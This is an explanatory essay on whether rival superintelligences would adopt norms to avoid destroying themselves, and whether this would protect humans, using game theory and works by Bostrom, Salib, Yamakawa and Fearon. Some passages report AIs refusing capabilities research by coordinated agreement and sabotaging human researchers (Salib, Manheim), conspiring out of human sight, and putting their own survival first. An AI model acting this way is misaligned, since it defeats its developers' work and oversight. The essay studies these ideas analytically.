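# Would Several Superintelligences Need Ethics to Avoid Destroying Themselves, and Would It Protect Humans?

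## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Much of the literature on its dangers considers a single one, powerful enough to take over the world. Other writers start from a world with several, none able to rule the rest. These machines would have different goals and control technologies that could wipe all of them out, much as nuclear states do today. Some of these writers infer that the machines would develop rules of conduct, perhaps even an ethics, to keep themselves safe, and some add that humans would benefit too.

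Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Several superintelligences exist, and none can overrule all the others.
2. Their interests conflict.
3. Each can do damage that none of them would survive.
4. If nobody manages the conflict, it will sooner or later cause that damage.
5. Norms, meaning shared rules of conduct whose breach has a cost, are the best way to manage it.
6. So the superintelligences will adopt norms.
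7. So humans will be safer.

The danger in steps 3 and 4 is that the superintelligences end or permanently cripple their own society. Humans first appear in step 7, which is a separate claim and needs its own support. Two rival kings, for example, can respect a border for decades while each treats his peasants as he pleases. *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, the last part of a long essay on the forum LessWrong that defends most of the argument, concedes this gap. It favors agents drawing the "moral sphere", the set of beings whose interests count, as widely as is practical, but admits to having no argument from first principles that they should.

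### Superintelligences and singletons

The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It allows such a mind to run on a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was clever in only one narrow domain. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and they do much worse than a single person in many fields, such as real-time conversation. Bostrom also noted that software costs almost nothing to copy, so artificial minds could soon exist in great numbers, although it might be more efficient to put all the hardware into one.

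The number of superintelligences is a separate question from whether anyone is in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or even a self-enforcing moral code that applied everywhere. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

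A singleton can contain any number of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, so a thousand superintelligences under one enforcer would still live in a singleton. In a non-singleton world, which many writers call multipolar, the rivals have no enforcer above them. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, describes it as a situation where no single agent takes over, and adds that predicting its course requires knowing how the agents interact as well as what each is like. The number of agents affects how they interact, and game theory applies most directly when there are only a few. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an "AI-oligopoly", a handful of distinct AIs competing in a semi-stable balance, from a world of almost innumerable AIs that forms an organised market society or falls into a struggle for subsistence.

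Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not. He favoured a good one partly because he thought arms races and similar coordination problems might have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top. On this view, the danger that is supposed to push rivals towards norms is a reason to prefer a world without rivals.

### One mind with conflicting parts

"Non-singleton superintelligence" can also mean one intelligence whose parts have different goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function (one rule that scores every possible outcome). They pursue different and even conflicting aims as the situation changes, and the paper argues that a truly intelligent AI would need the same flexibility. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes the same pattern in any system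 that delegates work to sub-agents with their own goals. For example, the human body relies on gut bacteria for part of digestion.

A single language model typically runs as millions of instances on different servers, each with its own inputs and instructions. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* leaves open whether each instance is an agent. Even if the instances are only parts of one agent, a model trying to take over would first have to get them to cooperate.

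The argument works differently for a divided mind than for separate agents. Parts that share hardware fail together, so step 3 is easy to accept. But a divided mind may be able to rewrite a troublesome part of itself, which rivals cannot do to one another. Most writers on the subject have separate agents in mind, and the seven steps fit that case best.

### Why a selfish agent would want rules

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* states it, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care about nothing except making paperclips. The argument therefore cannot assume good will and has to rest on instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it serves another goal. Self-preservation is the standard example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains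 that staying in existence helps with almost any other goal. Even a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips therefore has a reason to want rules if those rules keep it in existence.

Unfortunately, the usual list of such goals is longer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also names power, accumulating resources and eliminating obstacles, and a rival is an obstacle. An agent following the same instrumental reasoning would keep the peace only if it could not win a fight, and would otherwise try to conquer its rivals.

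Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to model the temptation to break an agreement. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, which means breaking the agreement for their own gain. Suppose A and B are superintelligences that have agreed not to build a certain weapon. Each can cooperate by keeping the ban or defect by building the weapon in secret. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

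| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the ban, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the ban, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the ban whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome that neither player can improve on for itself by changing its own behaviour alone. Both players end up there even though they can see that the ban is better for both of them. So even if norms are the best way to manage the conflict (step 5), it does not follow that the superintelligences will adopt them (step 6).

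According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), researchers on normative multi-agent systems, who study how obligations and prohibitions can coordinate software agents, treat punishment as a change in the agents' payoffs. If an offender loses *s* points for every breach, breaking the ban against a partner who keeps it yields 5 − *s*, which is less than the 3 for keeping it once *s* exceeds 2. Breaking it against a partner who also breaks it yields 1 − *s*, which is less than the 0 for keeping it once *s* exceeds 1. With any sanction above 2, then, both players do best to comply whatever the other does. In a singleton, the authority at the top can impose the sanction. Without such an authority, A and B must detect and punish each other's breaches, and punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff as well.

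The payoffs are also those of a rivalry that both players survive. If mutual defection destroyed them both, its payoff would be far below 0, and a player would no longer do better by defecting against a defector. The situation therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma less as the weapons become deadlier.

### Three things called ethics

In this debate, "ethics" can mean a norm in equilibrium, which agents follow because they would not gain by breaking it. It can also mean internalised ethics, a norm that agents follow even when they would gain by breaking it. Or it can mean impartial concern, which is giving weight to the interests of others whether or not they can help or harm you.

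In the example of A and B, B's satellites watch A's factories, and B will cut off A's supply of chips if it catches A building the weapon. A complies. Then a solar storm blinds the satellites for a month, and A knows it. If A still leaves the factories idle, it has internalised the ban, but if it starts building, the ban was only a norm for A. A also wants to test a rocket fuel upwind of a town. The ban does not mention fuel, the fumes cannot reach B, and the townspeople cannot stop the test. They are outsiders, meaning that the arrangement between A and B affects them but they had no part in making it and cannot enforce it. Only impartial concern would lead A to move the test. A could have no such concern and still keep its word to B when B cannot watch.

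While the satellites work, nobody watching A can tell whether it has internalised a norm or only follows it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* makes the related point that with language models, as with animals, the researcher may not know what mechanism produces the orderly conduct. A norm that an agent only follows can become internalised, at least in theory. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes software agents that infer accepted patterns from what others do and from the consequences, and gradually internalise them. An agent can internalise a bad norm as thoroughly as a good one, and the paper warns that norms which arise this way may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, particularly where they govern access to shared resources.

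*Morality as Cooperation Part III* calls agents that cooperate only while it benefits them psychopaths, and predicts that AI trained to cooperate only from self-interest will behave like them. This is a serious defect when the agents must uphold a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone, because even a one-month lapse in a century may be enough for the weapon to be used.

### Who has made the argument

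An early work on a related question, *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (Waser, 2008), proposed a foundation for ethics towards which intelligent behaviour would naturally tend. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), a book first released in 2014, discusses AIs negotiating with one another. Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, expected AI systems with different owners to value the same outcomes differently and therefore to compete. Such competition could go very badly for at least some humans, so the systems might calculate that they had to cooperate to protect the people they served. They might pool their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function.

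In this version, the arrangement includes some humans from the start because their safety is the reason for it. Which humans it includes depends on how the owners set up the machines. Hibbard writes the utility function of a privately owned AI as a weighted sum, Σ c(d)·u(d), where u(d) is the value that person d puts on an outcome and c(d) is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1 and might depend on how many shares each person owns. At the extreme, one person has all the weight, and if two such machines negotiated a shared function from their existing values, it would cover two people. Hibbard did not promise a good result even for the owners, and he thought it hard to be confident that several systems would help humans rather than harm them.

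*Morality as Cooperation Part II* gives the fullest statement of the argument. It assumes selfish agents rather than friendly ones, with different objectives and payoffs that broadly resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Money, computing power and protection from harm help with nearly any objective, so every agent stands to gain from cooperation. The essay concludes that the group will be forced to derive a moral code, meaning a set of limits on what each agent may do in pursuit of its goal. An agent starts by judging the actions of others by their effect on itself, and generalises these judgements into simple rules. It then asks of each rule whether agents in general could pursue their goals better or worse if everyone followed it. A paperclip maker that kills its rivals fails this test, and the others would be justified in eliminating it. Since it can foresee this, it may amend its code.

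According to the essay, a code without enforcement is not a stable equilibrium, because free riders will take the benefits of cooperation without contributing to it. Stability therefore depends mostly on sanctions and rather little on moral reasoning. That reasoning also presupposes who belongs to the group, since its test is only what would help or hinder the group's members.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on bargaining. Vallstrom argues that AIs that evolve, in a broad sense, will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things did.

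The most explicit recent version of the question is in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a workshop paper by the independent researcher Misaki Inoue (2026). Inoue sorts possible futures by how many rule and for whose benefit, following Aristotle's classification of constitutions. Two of the three scenarios come from Bostrom. The "ecosystem" scenario goes back to a 2017 interview with the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, who has since analysed how a society of superintelligences might destroy itself.

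| Scenario | Who rules | If rule serves the common good | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One AI, or the organisation that owns it | Monarchy or philosopher king | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | A few competing states or firms with superintelligence | Aristocracy, through strong treaties | Oligarchy, through destructive competition |
| Ecosystem | Many interdependent AIs, people and firms | Polity, a "symbiotic equilibrium" | Mob rule, or "collective dysfunction" |

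Inoue finds the self-interested motive for order in the ecosystem, where AIs would work to preserve their interdependence because a collapse of the system would threaten their own goals. Inoue calls this equilibrium theoretically robust but allows that it could fail if agents grab short-term gains, exhaust a common resource or pass errors along the network. The first two failures are the prisoner's dilemma again, because every agent wants the system to survive but would prefer that the others make the sacrifices needed to preserve it.

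A larger difficulty is that Inoue defines an ecosystem as a network in which AIs, people and firms depend on one another, and says that under this assumption it "inevitably" includes the common good. Because Inoue assumes this mutual need from the start, the paper cannot count as evidence that rival superintelligences would come to need one another, let alone us. The multipolar scenario assumes only rivalry and comes closest to the seven steps. Inoue rates cooperation in that scenario "theoretically possible but highly improbable".

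## How several superintelligences could destroy themselves

Superintelligences need rules to survive only if they endanger one another. The claim that they do appears in steps 3 and 4 of the argument, and the literature describes four ways the danger could arise: war with weapons of mass destruction, exhaustion of shared resources, successors or copies whose goals differ from their maker's, and runaway replication inside the society.

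Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the general case for expecting such dangers. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have diverse motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

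A non-singleton world has no global authority by definition, but the rest of Bostrom's condition may not hold for superintelligences. A superintelligence might police its own territory far better than any state can, and a group of ten might include none that would accept its own ruin, though one might if high intelligence is compatible with any goal. Bostrom also sets a low bar for devastation, such as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, so his hypothesis could be true of superintelligences even if nothing they invented could destroy them all.

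### War

By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find all the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track, warheads were more fragile and launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived more or less unharmed, so either side could have started a war just because it feared the other would attack.

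Machines may be easier to attack in this way than countries. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) suggests that weapons against networked machine intelligences could be comparatively easy to build, because designed software probably varies less than evolved organisms. If ten superintelligences run on similar code, one piece of malware might disable them all.

But an attacker whose first strike succeeds will survive, and may become a singleton. A war destroys the whole society only if the victims retaliate or the weapon spreads further than the attacker intended. Weapons designers have underestimated their weapons before. Scientists calculated that the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had expected to stay inert joined the reaction. Bostrom also describes technologies with a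 fatal flaw so well hidden that even perfectly coordinated powers would use them and perish. A treaty among rivals would not prevent this, since they would all have agreed to go ahead.

### Exhausted resources

A society can also ruin itself without any attack. Bostrom's example is a planet warmed 15 or 20 degrees by greenhouse gases. No single emitter causes the disaster, and each gains a little by emitting. Superintelligences would share energy supplies, raw materials and places to dump heat, so they could face the same problem.

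The more superintelligences share a resource, the stronger each one's incentive to overuse it. Suppose that overusing the resource gains an AI 1 unit and does 5 units of damage, which all the AIs share equally. With four AIs, each bears 1.25 units of the damage it does, which is more than it gains, so it holds back. With ten, each bears only 0.5 units of the damage it does, so it overuses the resource. If all ten do so, each ends up 4 units worse off than if none had.

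Running short of resources is probably the least deadly of the four routes. It is slow, and the parties can see it coming. A computer without power stops, but someone may be able to start it again. Shortages could cripple a society of machines or set off a war over what remains, but shortages alone would be unlikely to kill every member.

### Successors and copies

A superintelligence might build an AI that destroys it. The economist Joshua Gans gave an early version of this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, such as gathering power, and that it cannot make those AIs share its own goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Salib, drops the first assumption and weakens the second, arguing only that making another AI share its goal is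 hard. Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable maker for the same reasons that AI threatens humans, because it may not share its maker's goal, and if it does not, the maker is an obstacle to it. Salib says that an AI would "fear" its successor, meaning only that it would act as if it did.

An AI that duplicates itself or builds a better version could create a rival, even if the new machine has the same goal. For example, if a paperclip-making AI's goal counts only the clips it makes itself, a machine with a copy of that goal will care only about its own clips, and the two will compete for steel. Salib expects most goals to refer to the AI that has them in this way, because training rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do.

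The AI could instead give both machines a single shared score. That may not work either, because a system trained on a score can come to value something that only correlated with the score during training. The old machine might have learned to value bending metal, while the new one might discover casting and value that. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

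Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor, which means making the successor share its goals. Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn to align a successor. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that, if AIs have any say, progress will stall at roughly human level until they can align their successors. They might enforce the pause by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human researchers who carried on.

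Critics reply that some improvements, such as faster processors, don't require a new mind. Salib agrees that these are safer but suspects that a large enough gain in speed could change an AI's goals too. Other readers asked why an AI should build a successor when it could modify itself. Salib answered on the AI Alignment Forum that the modified AI might have different goals and would then want to keep them.

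Another reply is that AIs would face the same pressure to race that humans do. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, makes a case similar to Salib's and urges AIs to coordinate a refusal. He concedes that they may be unable to, and that companies could keep retraining them until they complied. A single exception would be enough to defeat the refusal, and if each of 100 AIs had an independent 1 per cent chance of building a dangerous successor, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent. A commenter on Manheim's essay doubted that the danger was so great, because an AI can run and study both its own program and the process that produced it, and so may find many improvements that leave its values largely intact. Another commenter described a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs declined to improve themselves because they did not expect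 to control the result. This is weak evidence, since such exercises mostly show what their players find plausible.

Taichiro Endo, an AI researcher, raised the same paradox in August 2025 at a panel of SIG-AGI (2025), a Japanese research group on artificial general intelligence. He asked whether an AI bent on preserving itself would build one superior to itself. Yamakawa replied that the AI would first test the new version in a sandbox, a closed environment, and then transfer control gradually. This helps only if the new version behaves the same way outside the sandbox.

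Salib's argument is strongest for AIs of about human ability. On Salib's account, AIs that reached superintelligence through their own efforts would have waited until they could align their successors, so misaligned successors would be unlikely to destroy them. Superintelligences that humans had built in a hurry, and any that were racing one another, would still face that danger.

### Runaway replication

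Copies can overwhelm their maker without being cleverer than it. If a program copies itself once a day and every copy does the same, there will be more than a billion programs after 30 days. Copies that spend resources on anything besides copying fall behind, so most of the population ends up doing little else. Manheim thinks a race towards bare subsistence would be almost as bad for AIs as for humans.

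Bostrom's closest parallel is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. There, the few most powerful actors can all behave well and still lose everything because somebody else sets off the disaster. Similarly, a handful of superintelligences might share their networks with billions of lesser programs, any of which could begin to spread. Sotos cites a theorem which implies that no algorithm can stop every possible piece of invasive self-replicating software, though a good defence may still be possible.

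### Yamakawa's digital life forms

*Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024) asks whether a society of "digital life forms", self-sustaining AIs that have outgrown human control, could avoid destroying itself. Yamakawa considers exponential replication the root of the whole problem. Using a type of diagram from the study of industrial failures and hazards, Yamakawa breaks the problem into smaller ones and pairs each with a solution, for 17 pairs in total. The problem at the top is how to survive one's own technology, and the seven at the bottom are concrete limits of life on Earth, all of which Yamakawa thinks digital life can escape.

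| Limit of life on Earth | Digital remedy |
|---|---|
| Brains come from self-replication, so offspring resemble parents | Build hardware to any design |
| Evolution tests only designs close to the parents' | Explore distant designs in simulation |
| Design data pass only within a species | Share all designs |
| Unlike creatures communicate badly and distrust each other | Use reliable digital communication |
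| Scarce computing power makes each individual optimise for itself | Use ample computing power to plan for the whole |
| An individual that stops is dead, so it must stay active | Save its state and let it lie dormant |
| Genetic information survives only in many living copies | Store data with little duplication |

The middle of the diagram shows how these limits lead to war. Living things multiply, and each adapts to its own surroundings. They compete for finite resources, and greedy groups overwhelm thrifty ones. They also favour their own kind, because they can breed with it and understand it, and this sets groups against each other. Such struggles did limited damage until one species acquired weapons that could devastate the planet. Digital life could leave most individuals dormant and start up only those it needed, in whatever variety was useful.

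A digital society could therefore do without exponential replication, but it might not. Copying is much easier for software than for animals. If nine superintelligences keep most of their programs dormant and a tenth fills every free computer with copies of itself, the tenth wins, by Yamakawa's reasoning about greedy and thrifty organisms. Asked at the SIG-AGI panel about a strategy of many births and many deaths, Yamakawa agreed that AIs could adopt one. Reliable communication would not guarantee restraint either, because a superintelligence could still lie over a perfect channel.

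The remedies work best if the AIs already share the same aim. Yamakawa calls the society decentralised, but its members share survival as a common goal, and a plan for the whole society determines which AIs are built, which get resources and which sleep. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a strong reason not to go to sleep if others decide when it wakes. If it accepts the plan voluntarily, the conflict of interests in step 2 has mostly disappeared. Otherwise, something has to force it to comply, and a plan that can override every member comes close to Bostrom's singleton. Yamakawa describes a peaceful society but doesn't explain how rivals would form one.

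The claim that humans would benefit has even less support. Yamakawa concludes that a properly designed digital society could become a stable foundation for human society, but none of the 17 solutions gives the AIs in it a reason to support humans. Yamakawa also expects AIs that start out serving human welfare to become more concerned with their own survival over time.

### How the odds change with numbers

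Sotos gives a simple formula for the survival of a society that several parties could each destroy. Let *E* be the number of parties that can destroy it, and *P* the chance that each party does so in a given year, whether from malice, error or bad design. The probability that the society survives *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*E*·*y*). If *P* is 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Powers able to cause total ruin | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Years until ruin is as likely as not |
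|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | about 6,900 |
| 10 | 0.37 | about 690 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | about 69 |

The value of *P* is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If *P* were one in a million, even 100 powers would have a 0.90 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Using an average can also be misleading, because if a single power is certain to use its weapon this year, the good behaviour of the other 99 makes no difference.

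The formula assumes that the powers act independently, but rivals who watch one another do not. If ten powers only ever went wrong in the same crises, there would be one chance of ruin a year instead of ten, and their probability of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 0.37 to 0.90. Fear of retaliation might also lower each power's *P*. But more rivals could raise it, because ten powers make 45 pairs that might quarrel and 100 make 4,950.

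At the SIG-AGI panel, Yamakawa suggested that perhaps only 10 to 100 AIs would hold final decision-making authority, because the more there are, the more likely it is that one runs out of control. If *P* is 1 in 10,000, 10 AIs would have a fair chance of lasting a millennium, and 100 would have almost none. Yamakawa also worried that many AIs might conspire without humans knowing. The formula leaves out this danger because it assumes that the AIs act independently. Limiting authority also reduces *E* only if it limits who can do the damage, since an AI with no vote but with access to deadly malware still counts toward *E*.

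### Backups, distance and defence

Superintelligences would have some protections that humans lack, the most obvious being backup copies. Anything with a fixed chance of dying in each period is almost certain to die eventually. Copies in different places lower the risk, provided that they fail independently. If each copy has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given period, three copies all fail together 1 time in 1,000, and six copies 1 time in a million. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that an entity can have some chance of surviving forever if its number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, which is very slow growth.

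An enemy can make backups fail together by hunting down the copies or exploiting a flaw they all share. Backups also protect individuals better than they protect a society, and if Salib is right about copies, activating several at once creates new rivals.

A society is safer if it is spread across planets. Sotos treats settlements on different planets as separate civilisations because one attack is unlikely to kill them all. If ten settlements each had an independent chance of 0.37 of lasting 1,000 years, the chance that at least one survived would be about 99 per cent. Sotos expects biological civilisations to acquire the means to destroy themselves before they spread to other planets. Software needs no air or food, so it might spread sooner, but malware can travel along any link the settlements keep open.

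Defence reduces the number of powers that can cause total ruin, because a weapon that everyone can stop can no longer cause it. But Sotos notes that defensive technology generally lags behind offensive technology. A defence that only one side has can also make war more likely, since that side no longer needs to fear retaliation.

| | Backups | Dispersal in space | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|
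| **War** | Help if the enemy cannot find or infect them | Closes it if no attack can reach every settlement | Closes it if all sides are protected |
| **Exhausted resources** | No help, since a backup needs power to run | Delays it | No help |
| **Hostile successors** | Help only if someone can still restore the old version | Little help if the successor can travel | Little help against a more capable opponent |
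| **Runaway replication** | Little help, since restored programs face the same swarm | Delays it if the copies can travel | Helps if it catches the copies early |

The case that the risk is small is therefore strongest for war, which most resembles the nuclear standoff behind the original argument. None of the three protections prevents the overuse of shared resources. An agreement to hold back would be most useful there, but overuse is also the danger least likely to kill everyone. A superintelligence with hidden backups, distant settlements and a good shield could also survive breaking agreements that a more fragile one would have to keep.

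## When rules among rivals hold, according to game theory

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals that have agreed to ban a weapon both build it, although both would be better off if neither did. Superintelligences that share a planet would deal with each other repeatedly, so one that broke an agreement could lose the others' cooperation later. Whether that risk is enough to make them keep their agreements depends mostly on whether the victim of a breach would survive to punish it.

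### Repeated play

Suppose A and B face the choice every year, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 3 if both keep the ban and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each follows the rule of keeping the ban until the other breaks it, then breaking it every year forever.

Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to points next year relative to points this year. If *w* is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. The weight is lower if the agent is impatient or if the game may end soon. A perfectly patient AI that faces a 20 per cent chance of shutdown each year has a *w* of 0.8.

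As long as B keeps the ban, A's two options are worth:

- keeping it for ever: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- breaking it now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Keeping the ban is at least as good as breaking it when *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An AI that gives next year at least half the weight of this year will therefore keep the ban out of self-interest, even with no authority to enforce it.

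Slow detection makes this harder. If B needs ten years to discover a breach, A collects 5 in each of those years before the punishment starts, and *w* must be at least about 0.93. A known final year is worse, because neither side can be punished later for breaking the ban in that year, so both will break it. Both then have nothing to lose by breaking it the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

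The punishment also has to be believable. In this example it is, because once A breaks the ban every year, B does better by breaking it too. A harsher punishment would deter even agents who are less patient, if they believed in it. If each side lost 5 points a year when both broke the ban, instead of gaining 1, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. But B would then lose 5 points a year by retaliating and nothing by giving in, so A might expect B to give in. Game theorists have found strategies that avoid this problem, for example by rewarding whoever carries out the punishment, but they work only if every player expects the others to follow them.

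### Many possible rules

The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it defends itself as well as it can. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, any pattern of play that gives every player more than its floor on average can be an equilibrium. The exact conditions differ slightly between versions of the theorem.

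In the game between A and B, either can guarantee itself at least 1 a year by always breaking the ban. Mutual restraint gives each 3, well above that minimum. Both also get more than the minimum under a rule that has B keep the ban every year and A keep it only every other year. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B does worse than under mutual restraint, but if it breaks the rule, both get 1 every year afterward. B will accept the rule if its *w* is at least about 0.85. Both breaking the ban every year is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

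Shared danger widens the range of possible rules. If each side loses 5 points a year when both break the ban, B's floor falls from 1 to 0, because B now does best by keeping the ban even when A breaks it. A rule that lets A break the ban nine years in ten and leaves B with an average of 0.3 then becomes possible. The danger gives both sides a reason to settle on some rule, but it also gives the weaker bargainer a reason to accept a bad one. Only players have floors, so a rule can hold however little it leaves anyone else.

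The folk theorem shows that rivals can keep rules without a central authority, as step 6 of the argument requires, but not that they will or which rules they will keep.

### When one strike can end the game

All of this assumes that the victim of a breach can punish it. Suppose instead that A has a weapon that might remove B for good. Each year from then on, A gets 5 if the attack succeeds, 0 if it fails, and 3 if it keeps the peace instead. If the chance of success is *q*, attacking has an expected value of 5*q*/(1 − *w*), and peace is worth 3/(1 − *w*). The weight on the future, *w*, cancels out, so attacking is the better choice for A whenever *q* is above 0.6.

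In the repeated game, patient agents kept to the ban because cheating brought a brief gain and a permanent punishment. Here the gain is permanent too, so an agent that cares about the next million years has the same threshold as one that cares about the next ten. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise, and repetition doesn't help because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

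B can protect itself by keeping the ability to retaliate. Suppose A's attack is certain to destroy B's main facilities, but B's hidden ones have a 0.4 chance of surviving and reducing A's payoff to 0. A's chance of winning outright is then 0.6, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. Missile submarines gave the Cold War superpowers this ability to retaliate.

Goodwill does much less. Suppose A values peace for its own sake, so that a peaceful year is worth 4 to it instead of 3. Its threshold for attacking rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so it will still attack if its chance of success is 0.9. B also may not be able to tell that A has goodwill. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that A will attack and remove it. With a *w* of 0.95, B does better by attacking first if its own chance of success is above about 0.21. With a *w* of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.06. Patience makes war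 more likely here, because a patient agent loses more if it waits and is attacked. If B could retaliate, and both knew it, B would have less reason to expect an attack.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

Most conflicts of interest never become violent. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses Fearon's account to ask when a conflict between humans and AIs would turn violent. Goldstein considers AIs roughly as powerful as humans, because a far stronger party has as little need to bargain as a person stepping on an anthill. The model should therefore fit dealings between superintelligences of similar strength, even if it does not fit their dealings with humans.

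War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Suppose A and B both want computing hardware worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 20 in the war whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives A more than 30 and less than 70, with the rest going to B.

More generally, if A would win with probability *p* and war would bring losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> for A and *c*<sub>B</sub> for B, as shares of what is at stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning and war would bring each side losses of 20 per cent, A's share could be anything from 60 to 100 per cent. Fearon proved that such a range always exists if the two sides agree on the odds, can divide the stakes as finely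 as they like and do not enjoy gambling. The range widens as the losses from war grow. If war would bring two equally matched AIs losses of 50 per cent each, both would prefer almost any split to fighting, including 95 to 5.

A theory of war between rational parties has to explain why they fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two convincing explanations, private information and commitment problems. He thought a third, indivisible stakes, was weaker.

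**Private information.** If A and B are each sure of winning, each expects 80 from war, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. The same is true if each puts its own chance of winning at 75 per cent, because each will then want at least 55. Each could tell the other how strong it is, but both gain by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Fearon proved for a simple bargaining game that announcements that don't themselves affect either side's payoffs leave the risk of war unchanged, unless the side making the demand chooses that demand at random.

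Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for instance, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew its own army better and had excellent intelligence on Russia's. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them how good its troops were, and revealing its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

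Rivals can also fight even when they agree on the odds. Suppose A does not know whether B's losses in a war would be 20 or only 5. If they would be 20, B will let A have up to 70 of the hardware, and if they would be 5, only up to 55. A can demand 55 and be sure of getting it, or demand 70 and risk a war worth 30 to A. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B's losses would be 20, the larger demand is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 on average. That is more than 55, so A will demand 70 and accept a one in five chance of war.

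In a **commitment problem**, both sides know everything relevant but still cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A first-strike advantage can cause this. If either AI would have an 80 per cent chance of winning by attacking first, each needs at least 60 to hold back, but the hardware is worth only 100, so no deal can satisfy both. At 65 per cent, each needs 45, so a narrow range of deals remains possible. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been large enough to rule out every deal. He thought it more plausible that they narrow the range of deals and so make other problems harder to solve. Malware that could disable a rival in seconds might be a more extreme case than any in the history he considered.

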